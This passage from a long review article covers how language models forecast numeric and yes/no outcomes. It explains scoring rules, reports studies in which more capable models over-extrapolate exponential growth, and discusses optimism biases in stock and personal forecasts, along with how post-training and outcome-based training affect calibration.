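They score each one with the pinball loss. If *q* is the forecast for the quantile at level τ (0.9 for the 90th percentile) and *y* is the outcome, the loss is

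τ(*y* − *q*) if *y* is above *q*, and (1 − τ)(*q* − *y*) if *y* is below *q*.

The loss is 0.9 times the gap when the outcome is above the forecast 90th percentile and 0.1 times the gap when it is below. Over many forecasts, a forecaster minimises this loss by choosing a value that outcomes exceed 10% of the time.

Suppose two forecasters predict how many people in a town will catch flu next month, and 100 people do. Their forecasts differ only in the 90th percentile.

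| Percentile | Forecaster A | A's loss | Forecaster B | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 50 | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| 25th | 80 | 5 | 80 | 5 |
| 50th | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 75th | 150 | 12.5 | 150 | 12.5 |
| 90th | 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 190 |
| Average loss | | 6.5 | | 42.5 |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is twice the pinball loss averaged over all percentiles, so these five give a rough CRPS of 13 for A and 85 for B. Lower is better. An equivalent formula is

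CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1[*z* ≥ *y*])² d*z*,

where *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most *z*, and 1[*z* ≥ *y*] equals 1 if *z* is at least as large as the outcome and 0 otherwise. The squared term is the Brier score for the question "Will the outcome be *z* or less?", and the integral adds up these scores over every possible *z*.

A single yes/no question uses only one value of *z*, so its score may not reflect B's mistake at all. Both sets of percentiles imply a probability of about 40% that there will be more than 120 cases. There were 120 or fewer, so both forecasters get a Brier score of 0.16. If B's 90th percentile had been two million, B's Brier score would still be 0.16, but B's average pinball loss would be about 40,000.

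Like the Brier score, the CRPS does not show whether a forecast was too high or too low. Researchers can find the direction by counting how many outcomes land above each forecast percentile, but the average error may point in the opposite direction. Suppose a forecaster underestimates nine epidemics by 300 cases each and overestimates a tenth by a million. The forecasts are too high by nearly 100,000 cases on average, though nine of the ten are too low.

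### A strategy game

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable models can make worse long-range forecasts. The study tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and measured capability with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each task, it calculated the rank correlation between capability and accuracy, which runs from −1 (a more capable model always forecast worse) to +1 (it always forecast better).

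Their first test used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations build cities, collect money and fight each other. The researchers let the computer play all sides, stopped each game at an early turn and gave the models a report of about 350 lines on its history. The models then forecast quantities such as a civilization's treasury or number of cities up to 210 turns ahead. The correlation between the models' capability and their accuracy was +0.67 for forecasts 30 turns ahead and −0.42 for forecasts 210 turns ahead.

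The reversal appeared in quantities that can collapse. Treasuries fell by more than 40% from their peak in 91% of the games, and territory, population and the number of cities each declined in 35% to 48%. All four had negative correlations at the longest horizon, though only the treasury correlation was statistically reliable by itself. The correlations were positive for a civilization's overall score and for its number of technologies, which cannot fall.

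Merrill and colleagues traced the problem to the top of the forecast range. On the quantities that can collapse, more capable models scored better on the 90th percentile at 30 turns (+0.78) but worse at 210 turns (−0.57), while scores on the 10th percentile were barely related to capability at either horizon. They suggest that more capable models detect growth and raise the top of the range accordingly, but leave the bottom unchanged. When the growth stops, the 90th percentile is far above the outcome.

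On yes/no questions about the same games, capability correlated with better performance (+0.45). To check whether the question format explained the difference, the researchers converted each set of percentiles into the probability of passing a threshold. When the same forecasts were scored both ways, capability correlated with better Brier scores (+0.50) but worse CRPS (−0.51).

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) gives an example of forecasts that were too optimistic. At the two longest horizons, about half of the civilizations' treasuries ended up below the forecast 10th percentile, when only a tenth should have. Overestimating a treasury counts as optimism because a full one is good for a civilization.

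### Growth that speeds up

The game is too complex to show what causes the reversal, so Merrill and colleagues generated 50 artificial epidemics with a standard model of infection. The model divides a population of *N* people into *S* who can still catch the disease, *I* who are infected and *R* who have recovered. Each day, β*SI*/*N* people become infected, where β measures how easily the disease spreads, and a share γ of the infected people recover.

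At the start of a simulated epidemic, almost everyone can catch the disease, so infections multiply by about 1 + β − γ each day, where β is the transmission rate and γ is the recovery rate. With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.15, both within the range the researchers used, infections grow by 15% a day. At that rate they would multiply by more than five trillion over 210 days, but the population was at most one million. The simulated epidemics peaked and declined after an intervention that cut transmission by 30% to 70%.

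The models saw 60 days of rising, unlabeled case numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. More capable models tended to be less accurate (the correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62). In a control experiment where a series grew by a steady amount and then dropped suddenly, more capable models tended to be more accurate (+0.61). When the drop was permanent, the correlation was +0.70.

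Crashes alone therefore do not cause the reversal. A forecaster who extends exponential growth for too long multiplies the error each day, while extending a straight line adds the same amount each day and keeps the error moderate. A model has to recognise exponential growth before it can extend it too far.

### Disease, prices and a null result

The team then used historical data, again without labels at first. The last column in the table shows what a forecast that overestimated growth would look like.

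| Series | Forecast horizon | Correlation of capability with accuracy | Too much growth would look |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | 30–210 days | −0.54 | Alarmist |
| Measles cases, 1,339 seasons in US states | 16 weeks | −0.42 | Alarmist |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | 12–48 months | −0.59 | Alarmist |
| House prices in 19 US cities | 36 months | −0.67 | Rosy |

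Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, inflation and housing series because they knew the growth trend had broken. Those results show that the reversal can happen on real data, but not how often. The measles data are more representative because they include every state and season from 1928 to 1962 with adequate records, all before the vaccine. The models received 12 weeks of data from each season, starting at the late-summer low. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (+0.64), but no better by eight weeks ahead and worse from 12 weeks on.

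Influenza showed no clear reversal. The researchers had specified in advance that the reversal requires growth that speeds up and may suddenly break, so it should not appear in every disease. The correlation was +0.14 in 50 flu seasons from recent US surveillance and +0.22 in explosive flu epidemics between 1919 and 1951. Neither differs reliably from zero, and the historical comparison included only seven models. Even the most explosive flu epidemics grew much less sharply than the worst measles outbreaks.

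The researchers kept step-by-step reasoning to a minimum in the tests on epidemics and prices, but the evidence so far suggests that models would still make the error if they reasoned for longer. When the researchers reran three of the strongest models with extended reasoning on a sample of measles seasons, the models' scores at 16 and 20 weeks hardly changed. In the strategy game, the reversal was somewhat stronger among models that reasoned by default (−0.56). Post-training also seems to contribute, since it increased the errors in the one model family that the researchers tested both with and without it.

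### Two explanations for the same errors

Models should forecast too many infections and too much inflation whether they have inherited a threat bias or mainly extrapolate growth. Only the housing data can separate the two explanations, because a threat bias should lead models to forecast too steep a fall in house prices, while extrapolating growth should lead them to forecast prices that are too high.

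The house-price data given to the models ended in December 2005, and the 36-month forecasts were for the end of 2008, after the US market had crashed. The more capable models made larger errors, as they would if they had predicted that the boom would continue. A model inclined to expect disaster should have done well. The correlation reflects only the size of the errors, so it does not prove that the forecasts were too high, but a pessimistic model could have made errors this large only by predicting an even deeper crash. Although rising prices hurt people who want to buy a home, few people would call a forecast that missed the crash alarmist.

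The measles results are even harder to explain by alarm, because most of the forecasts were too low. Sixteen weeks ahead, only 21% of outcomes fell below the forecast 90th percentile, when 90% should have, and only 10% fell below the median forecast. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same team, also found that measles forecasts were too low. Averaged across 28 models, 82% of outcomes at 20 weeks were above the forecast 75th percentile, when 25% should have been, and all 28 models set that percentile too low.

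Merrill and colleagues attributed the reversal for measles to capable models overestimating routine seasons. That explanation can fit a few extreme forecasts, but not the typical one. An underestimate can miss by at most the number of people who fell ill, whereas an overestimate can miss by any amount. The average CRPS for measles was above 100,000 cases for o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and one version of Grok 4.1, while three versions of Mistral Large averaged about 400. Averages that large almost certainly come from a few forecasts in which growth continued to implausibly high case counts.

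This also explains how capable models could be better calibrated but have worse average scores. Their 90th percentiles were higher, so outcomes fell below them more often, closer to the correct 90% of the time, but a few huge overestimates made their average score much worse. A health department using these forecasts would usually have prepared for too few measles cases and occasionally for an impossible number. Neither error looks like a consistent tendency to expect harm.

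### When the model knows what the numbers are

A forecaster who sees only unlabelled numbers cannot tell that they describe an epidemic, which will run out of people to infect, so Merrill and colleagues tried several hints. A sentence saying that the trend might or might not continue made no useful difference for COVID-19 or hyperinflation, but it helped somewhat for house prices, where the correlation shrank from −0.67 to −0.26.

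Naming the subject had very different effects:

- For COVID-19, giving the country and the starting date turned the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39.
- For house prices, identifying the data moved the correlation past zero.
- For measles and the simulated epidemics, it reduced the reversal without removing it.
- For hyperinflation, it changed nothing.

The improvement for COVID-19 may come partly from the model having memorized how the pandemic developed in a given country by a given date, which would not help it forecast a new disease. A second measles test largely avoids this problem because the researchers told the model only that the series showed a communicable disease in a population, without naming the disease, place or year. The correlation changed from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks, but only from −0.49 to −0.39 at 12 weeks.

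Ignorance of economic history does not explain the failure on hyperinflation. When asked what had been happening in each country at the time, four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. The other two were about Indonesia just before its currency collapsed, and they described that period accurately.

Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same gap between knowledge and forecast when forecasting Brazilian prices from the late 1980s. It identified a hyperinflation and noted that a currency reform could stabilise prices, then wrote "But following the trend" and gave median forecasts about seven million times higher than the eventual outcome. Because errors compound, overstating each month's growth factor by 39% is enough to make the forecast price level about seven million times too high after 48 months.

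The Brazilian forecast alone doesn't show whether fear or extrapolation produced it, because someone terrified of inflation might give the same number. The model's written reasoning suggests extrapolation, since it mentions a possible break in the trend but then goes back to extending it.

Better information can remove the reversal. Lee and colleagues simulated outbreaks in regions of 5,000 people, gave 24 models the disease's parameters and the first 20 days of infections, and had them forecast new infections up to day 60. More capable models were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.75 between capability and accuracy. But only seven of the 24 beat a forecast calculated from the standard epidemic equations using only the same information. The horizon was also much shorter than 210 days, which probably made runaway growth less likely.

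### Rare events in simulated worlds

One result from Lee and colleagues looks like alarm at first. They used Micropolis, an open version of the city-building game SimCity, in which disasters such as plane crashes can occur. They replayed each city's future 1,000 times from the same starting point to estimate the probability of every event. For 940 questions about events with a probability of 5% or less, the average probability was 1.5%. All 24 models overestimated it, with average forecasts ranging from 5% to 30%.

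Part of this follows from how the researchers chose the questions. When the true probability is close to zero, a forecast has almost no room to be too low, so even random errors push the average up. The same thing happened in Freeciv, a war game, where the models gave rare events an average probability of 13% to 34% when the true probability was about 2%. A rare setback for one civilization is often a rare success for another, so fear of bad outcomes can't fully explain why the models overestimated both.

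For Freeciv events with a true probability between 5% and 95%, every model's average forecast was too low. The forecasts barely tracked the true probabilities, with a correlation of at most 0.27 for any single model. Together with the overestimated rare events, this is more consistent with uncertainty than with fear. In Micropolis, more capable models overestimated rare events less, which also suggests a lack of skill rather than pessimism.

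### Stock returns

With share prices, it is clearer which forecasts are optimistic, because a higher return is good for the investor. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, gave GPT-4o up to ten years of monthly returns for an unnamed company. They asked for the expected return next month, a low value that the return should have a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high value that it should have a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The sample covered ten companies of different sizes in each of 50 months between 1926 and 2023, and produced 485 usable forecasts.

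GPT-4o forecast an average return of 2.0% a month. The past returns it was given averaged 1.38%, and the following month's returns averaged 1.12%. Compounded over a year, the forecast rate would produce a gain of about 27%, and the actual rate about 14%. The gap between the forecasts and the historical average was statistically significant, but the gap between the forecasts and the following month's returns was not (p = 0.11), because monthly returns vary so much. Chen and colleagues report that this second gap was highly significant in an earlier run with 10,000 requests.

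Fewer than 1% of the model's expected returns were below zero. When the researchers asked for the average monthly return over the next ten years instead, its forecast was 4.11%, which compounds to about 62% a year.

GPT-4o's forecasts of the average return were too high, but the top of its forecast range was too low. The actual return was above the high value in 19.3% of cases and below the low value in 11.4%, when each should have been about 10%. Only 69.3% of returns fell inside the range. A range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the company's past returns would have contained 78%. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, a summary of Green's January 2026 talk, describes the model as optimistic about the average and pessimistic about the upside.

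The two errors can occur together because share returns are lopsided. A stock can lose at most 100% but can gain much more, and a few months of very large gains pull up the average. GPT-4o seems to have moved the centre of the range upward without allowing for these months. Its low values were close to the historical ones, so it did not overstate the risk of a large loss. Its upper limit was low, whereas capable models in Merrill and colleagues' long-range forecasts raised the top of the range to follow steady growth. Monthly returns fluctuate too much to provide a smooth curve to continue.

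### Extrapolating good and bad news

GPT-4o did extrapolate from recent returns. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues showed it 12 weeks of returns for ten unnamed stocks and had it rank them by expected performance. The stocks came from contests on a website where people had made the same predictions. Both the people and the model favoured stocks that had recently gone up, although weekly returns tend to reverse. The model relied even more on the latest week than people did, and the part of its forecasts that came from past returns was negatively related to future returns.

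The human forecasters gave much more weight to past falls than to past rises, which is consistent with negativity bias. GPT-4o's forecasts responded most strongly to recent rises, though falls from several weeks earlier affected them much as they affected people's forecasts. If the model had copied the human pattern from its training text, recent falls should have had the strongest effect.

Extrapolation has no preference for good or bad outcomes, which a simple process can show. Suppose each value of a series depends on the one before it:

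*x*ₜ = μ + ρ*x*ₜ₋₁ + εₜ.

Here μ is a constant, εₜ is random noise, and ρ is the persistence, or how much of one value carries over to the next. With μ = 0 and ρ = 0.5, the best forecast is +5 after a value of +10 and −5 after a value of −10. A forecaster who believes ρ is 0.9 will forecast +9 and −9. If the series is a company's profits, this mistake makes the forecaster too optimistic after a good year and too pessimistic after a bad one.

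Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested models on series that do not explode. The models saw 40 past values and forecast the next two, and were then given further values one at a time. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash treated the series as more persistent than it was, as people do. The larger GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the true persistence. Greater capability therefore seems to reduce extrapolation in such series, which agrees with the result of the linear control in Merrill and colleagues' experiment.

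Chen and colleagues found GPT-4o's tendency to extrapolate hard to change. When they simulated monthly market returns with persistence from −0.9 to 0.9, the model put almost the same weight on the latest month, even in series where a rise was usually followed by a fall. Relabelling stock returns as changes in a company's cash flow made little difference. Adding a summary of research on extrapolation to the prompt cut that weight by about a third, and broader instructions to avoid human biases had less effect.

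Presenting the data differently could reverse the model's optimism. GPT-4o forecast returns above the historical average when given past returns as a bar chart, but below it when given the same history as a line chart of prices. The difference was 1.76 percentage points a month, larger than the optimism in the main test. In experiments, return charts made people more pessimistic than price charts did, so here too the model did not match human behavior.

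Most of these results come from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Chen and colleagues found similar extrapolation in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1-preview when they asked whether the whole market would rise or fall, but they measured the 2% average forecast only with GPT-4o. No one appears to have published the same test of expected returns on the leading models of 2026.

Models can also be less optimistic than professionals. *Can ChatGPT reduce human financial analysts' optimistic biases?* compares ChatGPT's forecasts for companies in a major Chinese share index with analysts' forecasts and the actual results, and concludes that ChatGPT can correct the analysts' excessive optimism. Financial analysts are known for optimistic forecasts, so a model can improve on theirs and still be somewhat optimistic.

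### Forecasts about individual people

Extrapolation cannot explain every optimistic forecast. Liu and Kirshner (2024), in *The Futures Too Bright*, had GPT-4 predict outcomes for individual people and found its predictions much too positive. The bias weakened when they presented the same task and data as a forecast about something other than a person. Since the data were identical, the model must have been responding to the subject of the forecast.

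Their other experiments suggest that the optimism came partly from GPT-4's ability to build a positive story from descriptive information. When a prompt describes an employee as ambitious and well liked, for example, the model can easily write a story that ends in a promotion. GPT-4 may also have learned to describe people favorably, though the experiment does not isolate that cause.

Weinstein described people's optimism about their own future compared with other people's, whereas GPT-4 was optimistic about people in general. Its optimism may still come from the training text, but not as a simple copy of self-serving human beliefs. The finding comes from one model that is now several generations old. In OptimismBench, whose scenarios were mostly about individuals and their projects, six newer models showed no strong optimism once the answer tilt was cancelled.

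A model's forecast may also depend on the user's tone. Tai, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models Reinforce Positivity Bias Toward Personal Future in Humans* that people tend to be positive about events in their personal future and that three models matched the emotional tone of their prompts. Such a model could seem optimistic when someone asks hopefully about a new business and pessimistic when someone asks fearfully, without having a general bias in either direction.

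Replies to investors provide a partial test of this idea. Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray (2025), in *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?*, collected posts about individual companies from r/wallstreetbets, a Reddit forum for amateur investors, and generated AI replies to them. To measure tone, they showed a language model each post with and without a reply and recorded the probability it gave that the share price would rise. AI replies raised this probability by 0.03 on average, and the real human replies lowered it by 0.23.

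The AI replies were more positive than the human ones even when the original post predicted a fall. If the model had been agreeing with the user, its replies to those posts would have been more negative. Telling the model to answer as a professional investor reduced the gap by only about 14%.

Almost all of the gap comes from the human replies, since the AI replies hardly changed the tone of the average post. The forum's members may be unusually harsh critics of each other's ideas. Balasubramaniam and colleagues also measured how bullish a conversation sounded, not whether a stated probability was too high, so the result is weaker evidence of optimism than GPT-4o's return forecasts. All of the AI replies came from a single family of small models, Mistral-7B, whose first version dates from 2023, and much larger assistants may respond differently.

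## How post-training changes the lean

Post-training changes how confident a model's answers are and how readily it rates a proposed statement as likely. No published experiment shows that post-training makes a model's predictions more optimistic or pessimistic.

### Why predicting text rewards calibration

During pretraining, the training program penalises a base model according to the probability *q* it gave the token that actually came next. The penalty is −log *q*, which is zero when *q* is 1 and grows without limit as *q* approaches zero. Suppose the training text answers a certain kind of question with "yes" 60% of the time and "no" the rest of the time. A model that always gives "yes" a probability of *q* has an average penalty of

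*L*(*q*) = −0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*).

The average loss is lowest when *q* is 0.6. With natural logarithms, it is 0.696 for a forecast of 70% and 0.673 for a forecast of 60%, so training lowers the 70% forecast toward the true frequency.

Most answers take more than one token, and the same answer can be worded in different ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris." Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the argument to whole answers. They sampled many responses to a question and used the share that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence, such as lowering every 70% to 60%, would reduce its penalty. They conjectured that pretraining should find such easy improvements whenever the model can predict, before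 it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

Their experiments support it. In more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, even small ones. They were poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step through mathematics problems, where a model usually can't predict its answer in advance.

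A base model that is calibrated on text may still be badly wrong about the world. Suppose newspapers mention threatened strikes mainly when they go ahead, so that 60% of the threatened strikes in the training text happen, compared with 30% in reality. A model that predicted this text perfectly would give a threatened strike a 60% chance of happening. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for reproducing whatever pessimism the text contains. Trivia questions would not reveal the problem, because most text about the capital of France names it correctly.

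### Why training on preferences need not

In preference training, raters compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores responses, with the penalty

−log σ(*R*(chosen) − *R*(rejected)).

*R* is the score, and σ converts the difference between the two scores into a probability. The penalty shrinks as the chosen response's score rises above the other's. Developers then train the assistant to write responses that score highly. Neither step compares a stated probability with what happened, so training doesn't discourage an overconfident answer unless the raters object to it.

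Rewarding correct answers doesn't solve the problem. If "yes" is right 60% of the time, a model that says "yes" with probability *q* gets an average reward of 0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*. The reward is highest when the model always says "yes", which means giving that token a probability of 100%. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that this kind of reward treats a confident error and a cautious guess alike, so accuracy can improve while calibration gets worse.

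The best-known early example comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which post-training made the model's calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites that report as one source of the common view that base models are well calibrated and post-training harms their calibration. It adds that earlier researchers tested post-trained models only in a chat format, which could partly explain the worse calibration. Calibration also differed greatly between model generations. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers to which GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 answers with a similar assigned probability.

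Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found one likely cause of the overconfidence. They took responses from a standard test of reward models and added a line to each stating high confidence (7 to 10) or low confidence (0 to 3). The reward models consistently scored the same response higher when it stated high confidence, whether the response was good or bad. The researchers also asked two models, before and after preference training, to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions. The models gave a range of ratings before the training and mostly high ones after it.

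More confidence does not always mean worse calibration. Researchers usually measure calibration error by sorting answers into groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, ignoring its direction:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*N*) × |average confidence in group *b* − share correct in group *b*|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in the group and *N* is the total. Leng and colleagues write that preference training worsened calibration, but their own figures for Llama 3 8B mostly show the opposite. Its calibration error fell on four of six question sets when it answered directly, and on five of six when it reasoned first. On school mathematics with reasoning, its accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, so it came closer to deserving its high confidence, and the error fell from 0.44 to 0.26.

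The reward used in post-training still affects a model's calibration. Leng and colleagues retrained the reward model to favour high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. On common-sense questions that Llama 3 8B answered directly, calibration error was 0.12 with this reward model and 0.17 with ordinary preference training.

Post-training can also improve calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-trained Qwen3 models had lower calibration error than their base versions, whatever their size. Post-training covers several kinds of training, which may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained further on example answers, using the same penalty as pretraining, were better calibrated than a third version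 trained on example answers and then on preferences.

### When overconfidence looks like optimism

Overconfidence pushes probabilities toward 0% or 100%, so it can look like optimism about rare disasters, just as shading answers toward 50% can look like pessimism about them.

*Evaluating LLMs as risk scores*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a test of 17 models with folktexts, a tool that turns survey records into questions about people. The details given about a person do not settle the answer, so the best response is a probability. On multiple-choice questions, the base models overstated the uncertainty and the instruction-tuned models understated it.

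This could mislead a researcher. For example, an outcome might happen to 30% of people with a certain background, while the base model estimates 40% and the tuned model 15%.

| Outcome | Base model (40%) | Tuned model (15%) |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a job | Looks pessimistic | Looks optimistic |
| Getting a promotion | Looks optimistic | Looks pessimistic |

Training would appear to remove the model's pessimism if a researcher asked only about uncommon misfortunes, and to cause it if the researcher asked only about uncommon successes.

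The instruction-tuned models were much better calibrated when asked in a chat to state a probability than when given multiple-choice questions. Users usually ask for risk estimates this way, so multiple-choice tests may exaggerate how overconfident the models' answers are in practice.

### Paired questions before and after post-training

Cho and Koshiyama asked eleven pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained chat version, the 60 paired questions from OptimismBench. Because the OptimismBench score measures how answers tilt, the table gives the sums of the two answers to paired questions, which should be 100%.

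| Model | Sum, base version | Sum, chat version | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 114.6% | 109.0% | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 87.6% | 78.6% | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100.4% | 84.5% | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 116.1% | 102.1% | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 116.1% | 99.9% | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.3% | 107.3% | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 93.6% | 118.7% | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 101.9% | 121.9% | +20.0 |
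| Llama-3.1-70B | 96.9% | 112.2% | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 82.5% | 136.0% | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 108.0% | 105.2% | −2.8 |

Answer tilt moved down in all five Qwen pairs and up in all four Llama pairs, so the effect of post-training seems to depend on the developer. The Gemma and Mistral results come from one pair each, and the Mistral base model gave a usable answer only 10.6% of the time, compared with 58% to 63% for the two Llama-3.1 base models. Cho and Koshiyama attribute the unusable Llama answers to the required answer format and found no link with whether the question was about a good or a bad outcome.

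These shifts don't show whether a model became more optimistic or more pessimistic. The 41-point rise in Llama-3.2-1B's sum could come from higher estimates of success, higher estimates of failure, or both. The paper doesn't report the two averages separately for these pairs, so readers can't correct for the tilt as they can for six of the commercial models.

Post-training did not generally make the models more consistent either. Across the eleven pairs, five sums ended closer to 100% and six ended further away. Cho and Koshiyama say post-training compressed the bias in all five Qwen pairs, but the sums for the two smallest Qwen3 models moved further from 100%, as the paper acknowledges for one of them.

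The base models had no shared tilt. Their sums ranged from 66% to 116%, although developers train base models on much of the same text. An assistant's tilt is therefore unlikely to come simply from that text. However, small base models may follow the instructions poorly, which would add differences unrelated to what they learned about success and failure.

Cho and Koshiyama suggest that the families diverge because Qwen's training put more weight on truthful answers and Llama's on helpful ones, but they did not test this hypothesis. Models in a family share much of their training, so the five Qwen pairs provide less evidence than five pairs from unrelated families would.

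### Runaway growth in Llama 3.1

Post-training also made Llama 3.1's long-range forecasts much worse. Merrill and colleagues tested the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models on 100 simulated epidemics, using both the base and post-trained versions. The prompt contained only the past case numbers, and each model continued the series ten times. The table shows the CRPS error of the forecasts 210 days ahead.

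| | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Median error, base model | 190 | 680 |
| Median error, post-trained model | 230 | 23,000 |
| Series where post-training raised the error at least tenfold | 41% | 63% |

Forecasts were worse in the larger model and after post-training, and worst with both. Post-training barely changed the 70B model's typical forecast but made a large minority of its forecasts much worse. It made the 405B model's typical forecast much worse too. The effect grew with the forecast horizon. Post-training did not raise the error tenfold for any series 16 days ahead, but at 90 days it did so for 27% of series with the 70B model and 51% with the 405B model. When the series grew linearly, post-training never raised the error tenfold at 210 days.

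The experiment shows that post-training strengthened extrapolation, with no sign that valence played a part. As with measles, errors this large must be overestimates. Overestimates look like alarm in an epidemic, but nothing in the prompt identified the numbers as infections.

The comparison also doesn't show which part of post-training is responsible, because Meta combined instruction examples, preference training and safety training and did not release the versions in between. A bare list of numbers is also more like a base model's training data than like a chat, so the format may have harmed the post-trained models more.

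### Post-trained models resemble people less

If base models have picked up human biases from text, post-training may remove some of them. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with about 26 million responses from 208,021 people. They measured how much probability various models gave to the responses people chose. In almost every comparison, the base model predicted people's responses better than its post-trained version did.

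The average difference was small, about 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. In the Qwen family, it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Post-trained models give less varied answers, which would make them worse at predicting people's noisy choices, but Binz and colleagues found that this could not explain the whole difference. The difference was among the largest in reasoning tasks. The researchers suggest that base models capture human shortcuts and biases, and that training for correct reasoning then overwrites them.

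If models inherit pessimism from human writing, it should be strongest in base models. Most studies test assistants, where it could be faint, so they may miss it.

Binz and colleagues did not report separate results for threat bias or negativity bias, so their averages can't show whether post-training weakens either one. The only base model Marks and Vollberg tested leaned toward gains, not losses. Post-training can also make models more human-like. Centaur, a model trained on human responses from an earlier collection of experiments, predicted people's behavior better than its starting model did, even on new tasks.

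### Training on real outcomes

Developers can reward accurate probabilities directly by training a model on questions whose answers are now known. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) did this with a 14-billion-parameter model, which read about a future event, gave a probability, and received the negative Brier score as its reward. On average, this reward is highest when the stated probability equals the true one, so a model that rounds 60% up to 100% loses reward.

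The same idea helps with ordinary questions. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had models give an answer and a confidence level. They added a Brier score for the confidence level to the usual reward for a correct answer. Reinforcement learning with the usual reward alone harmed calibration, while adding the Brier score improved it and kept accuracy high.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed comparison for forecasts in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that had already been post-trained, on 7,076 questions about news events and tested it on 965 others. The model saw only news from before a cutoff date. It answered each training question eight times, and training favoured the answers that scored above their average.

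They repeated the training with five scoring rules. Under each rule, a forecaster does best on average by giving the true probability, but the rules penalise some mistakes more than others. Calibration error fell from 0.110 to 0.043 with a logarithmic rule, which penalises confident errors especially heavily, and to 0.057 with the Brier score. A rule that concentrates on forecasts near 50% reduced it only to 0.095. The average Brier score improved from 0.186 to between 0.165 and 0.173. Most of these figures come from a single training run, so the small differences between rules may be chance.

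Turtel and colleagues' results suggest that the original model's forecasts were too high, although they do not report a plain signed error. Only 28.5% of the test questions resolved "yes", and the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the original model did. They also used a statistical model to divide the improvement into reduced systematic bias, better use of information and less random noise. Reduced bias contributed most for all five rules, although better use of information contributed almost as much for one of them.

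Overestimating "yes" in this way would be a yes-tilt. The questions covered both good events, such as a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine, and bad ones, such as US inflation of at least 4%, so lowering all these forecasts together doesn't make a model more optimistic or more pessimistic.

The training did more than teach the model to lower its forecasts. Giving every test question a 28.5% chance, the share that resolved "yes", would score 0.285 × 0.715 = 0.204, which is worse than even the untrained model. But only 27.0% of the training questions resolved "yes", so a habit of answering low would have helped on both sets. That habit could make forecasts worse on questions that mostly resolve "yes", and the researchers did not test such a set.

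*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that resolved questions may also appear in a model's pretraining data, so the model could seem to forecast an event already described in that data.

### Warnings, multiple estimates and recalibration

Most users cannot retrain a model, but they can change the prompt, ask for several estimates or correct the numbers afterwards.

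Prompts have done little to improve forecasts so far. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts with four models on 100 forecasting questions. Warning the models about overconfidence left the average Brier score unchanged, and warning them about anchoring (relying too much on an initial number) changed it by 0.001. Two prompts about base rates and frequencies improved it by 0.011 and 0.014, but these gains were not statistically reliable. The only reliable effects were harmful. Asking for Bayesian reasoning (updating a probability step by step as evidence comes in) worsened the score by 0.030, and asking the models to propose several forecasts, evaluate them and select one worsened it by 0.033.

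The warnings barely changed the forecasts. The average forecast was 45.3% with the plain prompt, 45.8% with the overconfidence warning and 44.1% with the anchoring warning. The two base-rate prompts lowered it to about 43%. All four models date from 2024, so current ones may respond differently.

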